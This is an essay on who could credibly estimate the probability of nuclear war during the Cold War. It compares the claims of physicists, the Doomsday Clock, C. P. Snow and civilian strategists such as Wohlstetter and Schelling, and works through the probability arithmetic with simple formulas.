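# Who could claim expertise on the probability of nuclear war during the Cold War

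## The question and who claimed to answer it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, that began soon after the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and had no nuclear rival until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. For the next 42 years, two hostile blocs had nuclear weapons. Physicists, strategists, military planners, political scientists and engineers all gave judgments on how likely a nuclear war was, some as percentages, and these differed widely. It was unclear which of them, if any, was in a position to know.

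Both governments relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation whose damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. The threat works only if enough weapons survive the attack to carry it out. By 1956 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, had studied how American bases would fare under a Soviet missile attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, links this work to the introduction of the terms "first strike" and "second strike" in strategic theory. A first strike opens a nuclear war by trying to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Both countries came to spread their weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that no surprise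 attack could destroy them all, which in theory left neither side much reason to strike first. Deterrence could still fail if a leader gambled, if a crisis ran out of control, or if a warning system falsely reported an attack.

Many policies depended on how likely nuclear war was. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, argues that fear of nuclear war was the main motive for arms control, from the hotline between Washington and Moscow to the treaties limiting missiles. Part of the case for Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme launched in 1983 to remove the threat from nuclear missiles, was that deterrence might fail. Civil defence, meaning shelters and evacuation plans, is worth paying for only if war might come and the shelters would help. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may discourage a deliberate attack, but it also makes a mistaken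 launch more likely. The right alert level therefore depends on which danger is greater, as Baum, de Neufville and Barrett point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018).

But governments seem to have made most of these decisions without estimating the probability. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe. The National Academies committee knew of no assessment of how such deployments affected the risk of nuclear war, though a classified one may exist. Baum and colleagues searched the literature for attempts to model or quantify the probability and found nine, only four of them from before 1991. Their list omits at least one other, by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) in *Accidental Nuclear War*, but even with additions it is very short for a subject on which so many people had firm opinions.

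### Which war, and by when

People who gave a probability of nuclear war often had different events in mind. The broadest is nuclear use, the detonation of at least one nuclear weapon outside testing, whether intentional or accidental. Scouras uses this definition and counts detonations anywhere in the world, because any use could end up involving the major nuclear powers. Nuclear war is narrower, since it requires a state to use nuclear weapons against another state. Baum and colleagues therefore exclude terrorist bombs and accidental or unauthorized detonations, unless these lead to a war between states. A nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union is narrower still, and the narrowest event is an all-out exchange in which the two fire most of their nuclear weapons. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the same book, Scouras writes that some nuclear wars could kill 10,000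 people or fewer and others a billion or more.

Each of these events includes the next, so the probability can only stay the same or fall as the definition narrows. Someone who puts any nuclear use at 20% and someone who puts an all-out exchange at 2% may not disagree. A conventional war between the superpowers falls outside this sequence, though it could easily have become nuclear. This matters for the most famous estimate of the period, President Kennedy's odds on the Cuban missile crisis, because he gave odds of "war" without specifying nuclear war.

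Even the number of past nuclear wars depends on how the event is defined. Under the definition that Baum and colleagues use, there has been one, in 1945, but there have been none if the count starts in 1949.

A probability also needs a period. The annual probability, p, is the chance that the event happens within a given year. The cumulative probability, P(T), is the chance that it happens at least once in T years. To get from one to the other, start with the chance of escaping: a year passes without the event with probability 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk, and if the outcome of one year has no bearing on the next, then T years pass without it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is the remainder:

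P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 42 years from 1949 to 1991 is 0.99^42, or about 66%, which leaves about a 34% chance of at least one. Multiplying 1% by 42 gives 42%, which is too high. That figure is the average number of wars, so it also counts any after the first.

| Annual probability | At least once in 10 years | At least once in 42 years |
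|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 40% | 88% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

The table shows that an estimate given without a time span can mean very different things. "A 10% chance of nuclear war" is a fairly moderate opinion if it refers to a decade, but if it refers to each year, it implies that the chance of surviving the Cold War was about one in a hundred.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Nobody thinks October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, was as safe as an ordinary month. Yet one year with a 34% chance of war and 41 years with none give about the same cumulative probability as 42 years at 1% each. A cumulative probability therefore doesn't show whether the danger was steady or concentrated in a single fortnight, and an annual probability for the Cold War is best read as an average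 over years with very different risks.

The assumption of a constant risk matters even more over long periods. If the yearly risk never falls, the cumulative probability approaches certainty however small the risk is, a point that both campaigners and scholars have stressed. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed that if the risk instead shrinks by a constant factor each year, the cumulative probability levels off below certainty. With a starting risk of 1% that shrinks by a twentieth every year, the probability over all future time is only about 18%. Scouras also doubts that a small yearly risk implies eventual catastrophe, because the world changes too fast to assume that the risk will not decline. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the risk actually declines, and the same changes could increase it.

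A less obvious reason independence fails is that the forecaster does not know p. Suppose an analyst thinks the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Putting the average, about 5%, into the formula gives an 88% chance of war over 42 years. But the analyst ought to calculate the two cases separately, which gives 4% and 99%, and then average the results to get about 51%. Each peaceful year is some evidence that the lower figure is true, which the simple formula does not account for.

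### The smaller questions inside it

Estimating the probability of nuclear war means answering several smaller questions that belong to different fields. The National Academies committee sorted the ways a nuclear war might start into seven classes. A state might attack to stop a rival growing stronger (preventive war) or because it believed the rival was about to attack (preemptive war). A smaller conflict might escalate, or a third country might provoke the two powers into fighting. War could also start through an accident, an unauthorized act or a decision based on wrong information. These classes overlap, and Baum and colleagues use a finer division of 14 scenarios, but the same few components recur throughout.

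| Component | Who knew most about it | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| How often serious crises occur | Political scientists and diplomatic historians | Records of past wars and disputes |
| What leaders choose to do in a crisis | The leaders and their advisers; intelligence analysts, for the other side | Experience; reports on foreign governments |
| Whether a crisis or a limited war escalates | Civilian strategists and military planners | Game theory, war games, war plans |
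| How reliable warning and command systems are | Engineers and the officers who ran the systems | Logs of false alarms, analysis of equipment |
| Whether someone could use a weapon without authority | Weapon designers and the commanders with custody | Expert judgment, later systems engineering |

Analysts studied escalation and unauthorized use differently because engineers could test a lock on a warhead but not how the Soviet Politburo would act in a crisis. According to the National Academies, analysts in the 1960s turned to war games, in which players act out an imaginary crisis, because they had no good way to calculate whether a crisis would escalate or one side would back down. For unauthorized use, they also began with expert judgment, but they could then use systems engineering to analyze how hard the safeguards were to defeat.

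People who knew one component well could answer only part of the question. Wallace and colleagues, who came from departments of political science, computing and mathematics, used false-alarm data from NORAD, the North American air defence command, to estimate how often a false alarm would be severe enough to trigger an attack. They put it at about half the time in a lengthy crisis, if the superpowers would launch on warning, that is, fire before the incoming missiles had landed. NORAD's records could not show whether a lengthy crisis would occur or whether leaders would really launch on a warning. The links between components got the least attention. Engineers became good at estimating the chance that a damaged bomb would explode, but the National Academies found few assessments of how such an accident might lead to war if it happened during an intense crisis. The hardest part of the dispute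 over expertise was how anyone could combine the components, and whether one person could judge them all.

### The claimants and their grounds

Scientists who had built the atomic bomb were among the first to address the question, and from 1947 their magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, printed a Doomsday Clock on its cover to show how close they thought nuclear war was. Civilian strategists, many of them at RAND, reasoned from the incentives each government faced. Military planners, civil defence officials and intelligence analysts had secret information, and they were also responsible for preparing for the war whose likelihood they were judging. Researchers asked panels of specialists to estimate the probability. Political scientists counted earlier wars and crises to see how often disputes between states had turned violent. People who had taken part in deliberations during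 the Cuban missile crisis gave odds from memory, which historians could later check against the archives. Engineers and mathematicians studied accidents and false alarms, some using techniques from reactor safety.

These people claimed expertise on different grounds. Some relied on technical knowledge, because they understood the weapons, the forces or the decision-making systems better than outsiders did. Technical knowledge is enough to answer some questions. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, recounts how theoretical physicists on the American bomb project met in Berkeley in 1942 and considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end all air-breathing life. They calculated that it was virtually impossible. That was entirely a question of physics, so physicists were the right people to ask. But the probability of a nuclear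 war depends on what governments do, which a physicist's training does not cover. Physicists did know a great deal about the consequences of a war, but that is a separate question from its probability. Crisis veterans knew how a few leaders had behaved on one occasion, but much less about the equipment.

Other claimants offered a method. In their view, an expert did not need to know more than anyone else about missiles or the Kremlin if he had a disciplined way of turning scattered knowledge into a forecast. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) defended this idea philosophically at RAND in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical structure in the exact sciences but not in engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. They concluded that these latter fields need tools made specifically for prediction,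 including the systematic use of expert judgment and simulations such as gaming. Probabilistic risk assessment, a similar method from engineering, estimates the probability of a rare failure by combining the probabilities of the steps leading to it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman says that it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, though he concedes that extending it from power plants to deterrence is difficult. Any such method is limited by the information available. Scouras observes that even the best procedure for questioning experts can extract only what they know or can work out when prompted.

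A record of correct predictions would be the most convincing ground for claiming expertise, since anyone can check it without understanding the physics or the method. At RAND, Helmer-Hirschberg (1947) proposed in *An Experiment in Estimation* to test the "predicting reliability" of the available staff, with further experiments on whether larger groups or more information would help. In a later RAND study, *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown asked people in July 1970 for probabilistic forecasts of quantities in December of that year, then scored them against the actual values. These values tended to fall in the tails of the forecasts, where people had put little probability, so the forecasters were overconfident. Only four of the 31 beat the group's consensus: two undergraduates, in history and economics, and two graduate students, in counsellor education and opera. This was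 a single round with a small sample, but it doesn't support the idea that one can pick out good forecasters by their field.

Brown had his answers within five months, but a forecaster of nuclear war might wait a lifetime for one and even then learn little. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, the chance of going 42 years without one would be 96%. At 1% a year it would be 66%, so the absence of a war over that period barely favours the lower estimate. Anyone who claimed a good forecasting record had earned it on other questions, and had to argue that the skill carried over to this one.

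## Physicists: knowledge of the weapons

Physicists could settle without outside help whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller, later a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, first raised the fear in 1942. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, his calculations suggested that a fission explosion, which gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to start runaway fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. He took the worry to Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division and knew as much about fusion as anyone. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the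 chance.

Bethe and others concluded that the air would not burn, and in July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in an August 1946 report for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Scouras writes that the same calculations had justified going ahead with Trinity, though the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail.

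The three men treated the problem as a contest between heating and cooling. Fusion would heat the air, and radiation would cool it. A fire can spread only if the heating is faster, so they calculated a safety factor for each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If this stayed above 1 at every temperature, the fire would go out.

To estimate the energy gained, they looked mainly at collisions between nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and oxygen nuclei are more stable. Nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two close enough to touch would always react, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most productive of the likely ones. Physicists had measured reactions between nitrogen and neutrons, which even at their peak were about sixteen times less likely than they assumed for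 two nitrogen nuclei. To estimate the energy lost, they counted the radiation that hot electrons give off, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

Even on these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, just above a temperature of 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to consume more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material with perfect efficiency. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a still larger fireball, light would also carry off energy by colliding with the electrons, a loss that the main comparison had left out. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" nonetheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

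Not every physicist could judge this argument. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, so he was a layman on this question. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, revived the fear with a warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied to him, and the dispute ended in 1979 when two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, produced a calculation that other physicists could check. They found that igniting the oceans would require water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

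The method worked because replacing each unknown in the 1946 report with its worst plausible value still gave a reassuring answer. Nobody could do this for the probability of war. Someone who assumes frequent crises, reckless leaders and unreliable warning systems will conclude that war is nearly certain, while the opposite assumptions make it seem nearly impossible. Physics does little to narrow that range. Governments may also change course because they fear a war, whereas predictions have no effect on how nitrogen behaves. Teller saw this difference as early as October 1945, when he assured the physicist Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere and added that its danger lay "in human behavior".

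### The *Bulletin* and its Clock

Because physicists had built the bomb, the public listened to them on the human question as well. Some had already tried to influence policy in secret. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first refused published terms of surrender. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist at the Chicago laboratory, helped write the Franck Report of June 1945, whose signatories warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. That December, Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

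*The atomic bomb* (2017), an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, raises the question of whether men like Szilard, Teller and Niels Bohr were qualified to help make strategy. The answer depends on what they were claiming. In 1945 and 1946, groups of project scientists told the public that no secret protected the American monopoly, that other countries could build a bomb within a few years, and that no adequate defence was likely. These were mostly technical judgments, and the people making them had developed the processes and the equipment. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

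But the scientists' prominence went beyond their technical knowledge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* describes how work on the bomb gave them power and left many of them uneasy about its results, and quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that "the physicists have known sin". Guilt was a good reason to speak out about nuclear war, but it didn't help anyone estimate how likely one was. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official account of the project in 1945, described the questions it raised as political and social, not technical.

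The scientists' best-known judgment about the danger is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a project physicist, designed it for the *Bulletin*'s cover in 1947 and set it at seven minutes to midnight, largely because that looked right on the page. Rabinowitch decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973, then a board took over. The Cold War setting closest to midnight was two minutes, in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. The farthest was seventeen minutes, in 1991, after they had signed a treaty reducing their long-range weapons and taken many weapons off high alert.

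Nobody has ever defined the Doomsday Clock's scale. Scouras asks whether ten minutes to midnight means half the probability of five, which can't be answered because a setting comes with neither a probability nor a period. He also objects that the *Bulletin* has explained its changes only briefly and may have had other motives, such as promoting arms control treaties or drawing attention to itself. The lack of a scale seems the most serious problem, because no series of events could show that a setting of seven minutes was wrong, whereas a forecaster who gives probabilities such as 10% in ten years can be checked for calibration over many forecasts.

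The Clock also cannot register a short crisis. It stood at seven minutes throughout October 1962, the same setting as in 1947, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. Anyone judging the danger by the Clock would conclude that the Cuban missile crisis fell in a period of declining risk. That might be right about the average risk over several years, which can fall despite a very dangerous fortnight, but it would be little use to someone who wanted to know the chance of getting through the fortnight. The Clock likewise ended 1991 at its most optimistic setting, a few months after an attempted coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had put control of a nuclear superpower in doubt.

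Scouras nonetheless grants that the Clock has followed the broad trends in the nuclear threat, so far as these depend on the political climate. The Clock can reasonably be described as a measure of how worried a group of informed people were about relations between the nuclear powers. It has been a poorer measure of that worry since 2007, when the *Bulletin* added climate change and developments in the life sciences to the dangers it covers. The January 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight was closer than any during the Cold War, but it does not show that nuclear war had become more likely than in 1953, because the two settings refer to different sets of dangers.

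### Snow's ten years

Unlike the keepers of the Clock, C. P. Snow gave a deadline. He had trained as a physicist in Cambridge, and by 1960 he was a novelist, a former British official and a well-known commentator on science. At Dartmouth College that year, he said that the symposium he was closing had asked some of the right questions without finding the right answers (Snow, 1960, *Honorary Degree Assembly*). He was much less modest in December, addressing the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York.

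In that speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow argued that scientists have a duty to tell the public what they know, including two facts about nuclear weapons. The first, which he called an engineering truth, was that plutonium is relatively easy to make and a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. He added that even the best-informed people overestimate how long this takes. The second, a statistical truth, was that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will explode "through accident, or folly, or madness", and that the motives do not matter.

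He concluded from these that governments faced a choice. They could accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, which carried some risk. If they did not, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty, and said that a sane man does not hesitate between a risk and a certainty.

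Snow's claim was more modest than it sounded, because he predicted nuclear use rather than nuclear war, and only if there was no test agreement. No nuclear weapon went off outside testing in those ten years, but the partial test ban of 1963 makes it hard to say whether his condition was met.

His statistical argument is correct as far as it goes. Suppose that each weapon has the same chance q of exploding in a given year, independently of the others. With N weapons over T years, the chance of at least one explosion is:

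P = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

Snow's argument applies the formula for cumulative probability to weapons as well as years. The American stockpile held roughly 30,000 weapons in the mid-1960s. If q, the chance that a given weapon explodes in a given year, is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one explosion among that many weapons over ten years is about 95%. If q is one in ten million, the chance is about 3%. Snow's certainty depends entirely on q, which he did not estimate. An explosion will occur given enough weapons, but his argument does not show that 30,000 weapons or ten years would be enough.

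The motives also matter more than Snow allowed. Engineers can make an accidental detonation less likely by redesigning the weapon, and a good safety device lowers q for thousands of weapons at once. The chance that a government will use its weapons deliberately depends on what it expects its enemies to do. Ten thousand more weapons might increase that chance or might reduce it by strengthening deterrence, and statistics cannot show which. Snow knew about plutonium from his own field, but he had no particular source for q and spoke of both with the same confidence. The later forecasts by Harvard and MIT specialists in 1974–75 and Hellman's engineering analysis also involved danger accumulating over time, and they too needed a figure for the yearly risk.

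### Wohlstetter's attack and the replies

Albert Wohlstetter, known for his RAND studies of how American bombers might survive a surprise attack, answered the scientists in *Scientists, Seers and Strategy*, a 1963 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that competence in physics does not carry over to strategy, which depends on matters such as the vulnerability of the other side's forces and what each government believes about the other.

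Wohlstetter was also suspicious of the form of forecasts like Snow's. In a 1963 passage reproduced in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he urged extreme scepticism towards any sweeping prediction that comes with a demand for urgent and sweeping action. He complained of "apocalyptic pairs of alternatives" and gave one from each side of the debate: that we must destroy the Russians before they destroy us, and that we must disarm before the world is annihilated. Snow's choice between a risk and a certainty has the same structure. If one option is certain disaster, almost any alternative looks sensible, and nobody has to ask how well it would work. This is a good reason to check the prediction carefully, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is false. People who believe in a danger normally recommend doing something about it, as Wohlstetter did when he wrote about vulnerable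 bombers.

The strongest evidence for his view is that physicists disagreed so much. Teller opposed a test ban and Bethe supported one, though both knew the relevant physics. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist with a Nobel Prize, thought nuclear weapons made a major war very unlikely. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, named him among those who supposed that the weapons deterred war almost automatically. Snow, who had also trained in physics, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that some of the weapons were bound to explode, so the physics they shared cannot have decided the matter.

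Wohlstetter had no claim to the subject either, if a claim has to come from a degree. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) recalled that he had spent nearly a decade in mathematical logic and the logic of science before leaving to learn some social science. His case suggests, as he would presumably have said, that people can become competent in strategy by studying it, but then a physicist could do so too. Blackett had studied real military operations during the Second World War, using statistics to improve the protection of convoys against submarines, and few of the civilian strategists had comparable experience.

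Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who had become chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, replied for the scientists in a review for the *Spectator* magazine, *Scientists and Government* (Zuckerman 1964). He called a related essay by Wohlstetter, "Strategy and the Natural Scientists", both petulant and eloquent, and made two main objections to it. The first was that Wohlstetter's British targets, Snow, Blackett and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, did not represent the thousands of scientists who worked for the government or advised it. The second was that Wohlstetter had exposed the scientist's weaknesses as a maker of policy but had given no reason to think that an economist or a student of politics would do better. Zuckerman was equally unimpressed by an essay in the same book by Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, who claimed that the strategists used scientific method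 but was vague about what it was.

The first objection is weak because Wohlstetter was complaining about scientists who made public claims on the strength of their reputation, and the existence of quieter colleagues does not answer that complaint. The second objection is much better. Even if physicists lack expertise on war, it does not follow that anybody else has it, and by 1964 no strategist had tested a theory of nuclear war against one in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Zuckerman was still arguing the point twenty years later. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the historian Gregg Herken, whose book on the strategists Zuckerman had criticised, suggested that Zuckerman's real grievance was that the strategists had received more attention than "pragmatic scientists".

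The political scientist Green made the most detailed version of the argument in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the magazine *Dissent*. He wrote that the strategists had "as yet no science or even the hope of one". His main example was Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who had himself trained as a physicist and who wrote about surviving a nuclear war. Green pointed out that Kahn's figures for the dead in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million in different passages, with no apparent principle for choosing between them. Nobody had ever observed civil defence in a nuclear war, so Kahn's inputs were assumptions, though his calculations made them look like findings.

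Green applied the same test to work that did use experiments. Thomas Schelling, an economist, had asked pairs of people to divide $100 without communicating, and found that they often chose the same split. He had discussed such results alongside the possibility of hostile governments reaching unspoken limits in a war. Green objected that the players shared a culture and had no quarrel with each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility among his volunteers, he reached much more pessimistic conclusions about cooperation. Green saw no reason to believe one set of experiments over the other.

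None of this supports Snow's prediction, which needed a figure for the yearly risk whether or not the strategists had a science. But it does undermine Wohlstetter's assumption that the strategists would know the answer once the physicists were excluded. Green did not think they would. He thought any competent intellectual could understand everything in the debate except the classified material. He left the question of how much a nuclear power would tolerate in a crisis to scholars of world politics, if they could be sober about it, and to "the inspired guesswork of statesmen".

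## Civilian strategists: reasoning from incentives

The strategists whom Green attacked were mostly economists and mathematicians, and few had fought in a war. Their confidence came partly from operational research, the wartime use of scientists to study military operations. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how British aircraft hunting German submarines set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, the depth an average submarine reached after sighting the plane. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat reports that a submarine that deep was out of sight and usually escaped, while one still near the surface, at about 25 feet, could be hit. They recommended the shallower setting, and it worked so well that captured German crews suspected a new explosive. The scientists could give useful advice without having hunted submarines because every attack added to their data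 and tested their recommendations.

RAND tried to extend this approach to a war that had not happened. In 1947 Helmer-Hirschberg, then in its mathematics division, suggested that military problems also needed economists and political scientists. John Williams, the head of the division, was devoted to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. To apply it to a real conflict, an analyst needs numbers for how much each side values each outcome and how likely the uncertain events are. The mathematicians did not have these numbers, and Williams hoped social scientists would supply them.

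Alain Enthoven, an economist, spent four years at RAND before moving to the Pentagon, where he ran the Office of Systems Analysis under Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. When an Air Force officer doubted his advice on planning for nuclear war, he is supposed to have replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, quotes the remark from Fred Kaplan's history of the strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Kaplan's book came out about twenty years after the exchange, so the remark is secondhand and its exact wording is uncertain. Michaels adds that Herman Kahn similarly asked a military critic how many thermonuclear wars he had fought recently.

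The retort removes the general's advantage without giving Enthoven one. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022), writing in the *Bulletin*, drew the more natural conclusion that everyone is an armchair general about nuclear war. Enthoven also needed to claim that analysis was a better guide than military judgment. He did so in a lecture at the Naval War College, saying there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age" to dispassionate, cold analysis (quoted in *Defense*, Time's profile of him at 32). In a later interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, he criticized professional experience on the grounds that people prefer the tools they trained with, so a man who has spent his life flying bombers will want more bombers even after missiles have made them a poor use of money.

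Enthoven's best evidence was a count of the Soviet army. Before McNamara, he told the broadcaster WGBH, civilians in the Pentagon dealt with budgets and left military requirements to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the accepted figures, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions from an army of about two million men, while the United States had 16 from one million. Enthoven's analysts found that a Soviet division was less than half the size of an American one. When they counted men, guns and tanks instead, they found that the two alliances had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. This is Enthoven's own account of his success, but it is a good example of outsiders correcting professionals. The analysts succeeded partly because soldiers and tanks can be counted, and they had no comparable way to find out whether Soviet leaders would attack.

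Michaels also objects to the premise of the retort. He thinks there is plenty of relevant experience if the subject is wars and crises involving nuclear states, because leaders in dozens of these had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and never did after 1945. This seems right, and it favours people who had studied or taken part in those decisions over both Enthoven and the general.

### Wohlstetter's delicate balance

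The most influential argument from incentives was Albert Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. Wohlstetter disagreed with Blackett and others who thought deterrence was almost automatic. He argued that a country could have enough bombs to destroy its enemy several times over and still fail to deter it, if the enemy could destroy most of those bombs on the ground.

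He listed six things that a retaliatory force must do. It must operate steadily in peacetime at a cost the country can afford, and survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must then decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The surviving aircraft or missiles must reach enemy territory, get through its defences, and destroy their targets despite any shelters.

Some invented numbers show why survival mattered so much to him. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers, and each of the last four obstacles stops 20% of the bombers that reach it. If 90% survive an attack, about 370 complete their missions. If only 10% survive, about 40 do. The real number would probably be lower, since air defences that a massed attack would overwhelm can cope with a few scattered bombers. Someone who compared only the two countries' peacetime forces would see no difference between these cases.

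Wohlstetter's argument led to specific advice, which Enthoven later applied in the Pentagon. Enthoven opposed the B-70, a fast and very expensive bomber, because it would be kept at a few air bases that Soviet missiles could destroy. He preferred submarines and missiles in scattered concrete silos. The Air Force answered that commanders could launch bombers on a warning and recall them if the alarm was false. Enthoven replied in the American Heritage interview that this supposed advantage resulted from the bombers' vulnerability, which would force commanders to launch them on a warning.

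None of this gave a probability of war. A balance can be delicate, because it depends on careful choices about forces, without being likely to fail. Wohlstetter described what the Soviet Union might be able to do and did not claim that its leaders were eager to do it. Michaels finds this gap in most scenarios of nuclear use, including the Soviet first strike that Americans debated throughout the Cold War. The scenarios begin after a government has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they leave out its reasons. This criticism is only partly fair to Wohlstetter, who wrote that striking first might look like the smaller risk to Soviet leaders if they were losing a war on their borders, facing revolts among their satellites, or expecting an American attack. But he had no way to say how often such circumstances would arise.

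### Schelling on accidents and decisions

Schelling (1960) wrote about the fear of being attacked first in "Meteors, Mischief, and War", published in the *Bulletin* three months before Snow's speech in New York. He complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. He thought the best of them was Peter Bryant, whose *Red Alert* describes an American general who tries to commit his country to an all-out attack. Stanley Kubrick adapted the novel into the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), did much to give RAND its reputation for calculating ruthlessness.

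Schelling accepted that radar operators might mistake seagulls or meteors for an attack, that a bomb might fall out of an aircraft, and that a disturbed officer might get past the screening. But "accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." Snow predicted only that some weapons would explode, whatever the motive. Schelling wanted to know what would make a government respond to such an explosion by launching the rest.

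His answer was the advantage of striking first. A government that loses nothing by striking an hour after its enemy can wait for better evidence, but one that might lose most of its missiles in that hour is under strong pressure to act on whatever evidence it has. It also knows that the enemy is under the same pressure, which is another reason to expect an attack. Each side may then want to strike because it thinks fear could drive the other to attack.

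Deterrence therefore has to work on a frightened leader as well as a calm one. A calm leader weighs starting a war against continued peace, but a frightened one weighs it against a much worse war that he thinks is about to start anyway, so attacking can seem to him the cautious choice. More American weapons do not necessarily help, because the United States' ability to retaliate deters him, but its ability to strike first gives him a reason to hurry.

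If a country's weapons can survive an attack, it can wait before using them. Its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty strike and can also wait. Schelling contrasted such weapons with those that depend on warning. A force that can launch within fifteen minutes may be a powerful deterrent, but at every alarm its owner must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the force.

He argued that keeping some bombers in the air at all times might make war less likely, even if critics were right that it would cause more accidents. With those bombers safe from attack on the ground, American leaders would feel less need to act on an ambiguous warning. He also argued that disarmament could make both sides more nervous, because a smaller force has fewer weapons to go wrong but may be easier to destroy.

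Some of his advice needed no estimate of the danger. If an alarm put both superpowers on high alert, each would be afraid to stand down before the other. He suggested that they plan in advance how to stand down together, with observers ready to go wherever the host country wanted them, so that it could prove its good intentions.

### A worked illustration

Schelling gave no figures, but his argument can be put in a simple form. Suppose a government that strikes first will lose an amount a, because some of the enemy's weapons will survive and hit back. If the enemy strikes first, it will lose a larger amount, b. Peace costs nothing. If the government thinks that the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting costs it p × b on average, while striking costs a for certain. It loses less by striking when:

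p > a/b

In an example with invented numbers, a government whose enemy has vulnerable weapons might lose 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so a/b is 0.4. If it puts the chance of attack at 50%, it expects to lose 50 by waiting and 40 by striking, so it strikes. If the enemy's weapons are well protected, striking first might mean losing 80, so a/b is 0.8. The same government, with the same fear of attack, now waits because its enemy's weapons are safer.

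Mutual fear makes the difference larger. Suppose an alarm leads each government to put the chance of attack at 0.3, and each raises its estimate to 0.45 on realising that the other is frightened too. That is enough to start a war if the threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.8. By the same reasoning, civil defence would make starting a war more tempting, even though it would save lives if war came. If shelters saved 20 in either kind of war, losses would fall from 40 and 100 to 20 and 80, lowering the threshold a/b from 0.4 to 0.25.

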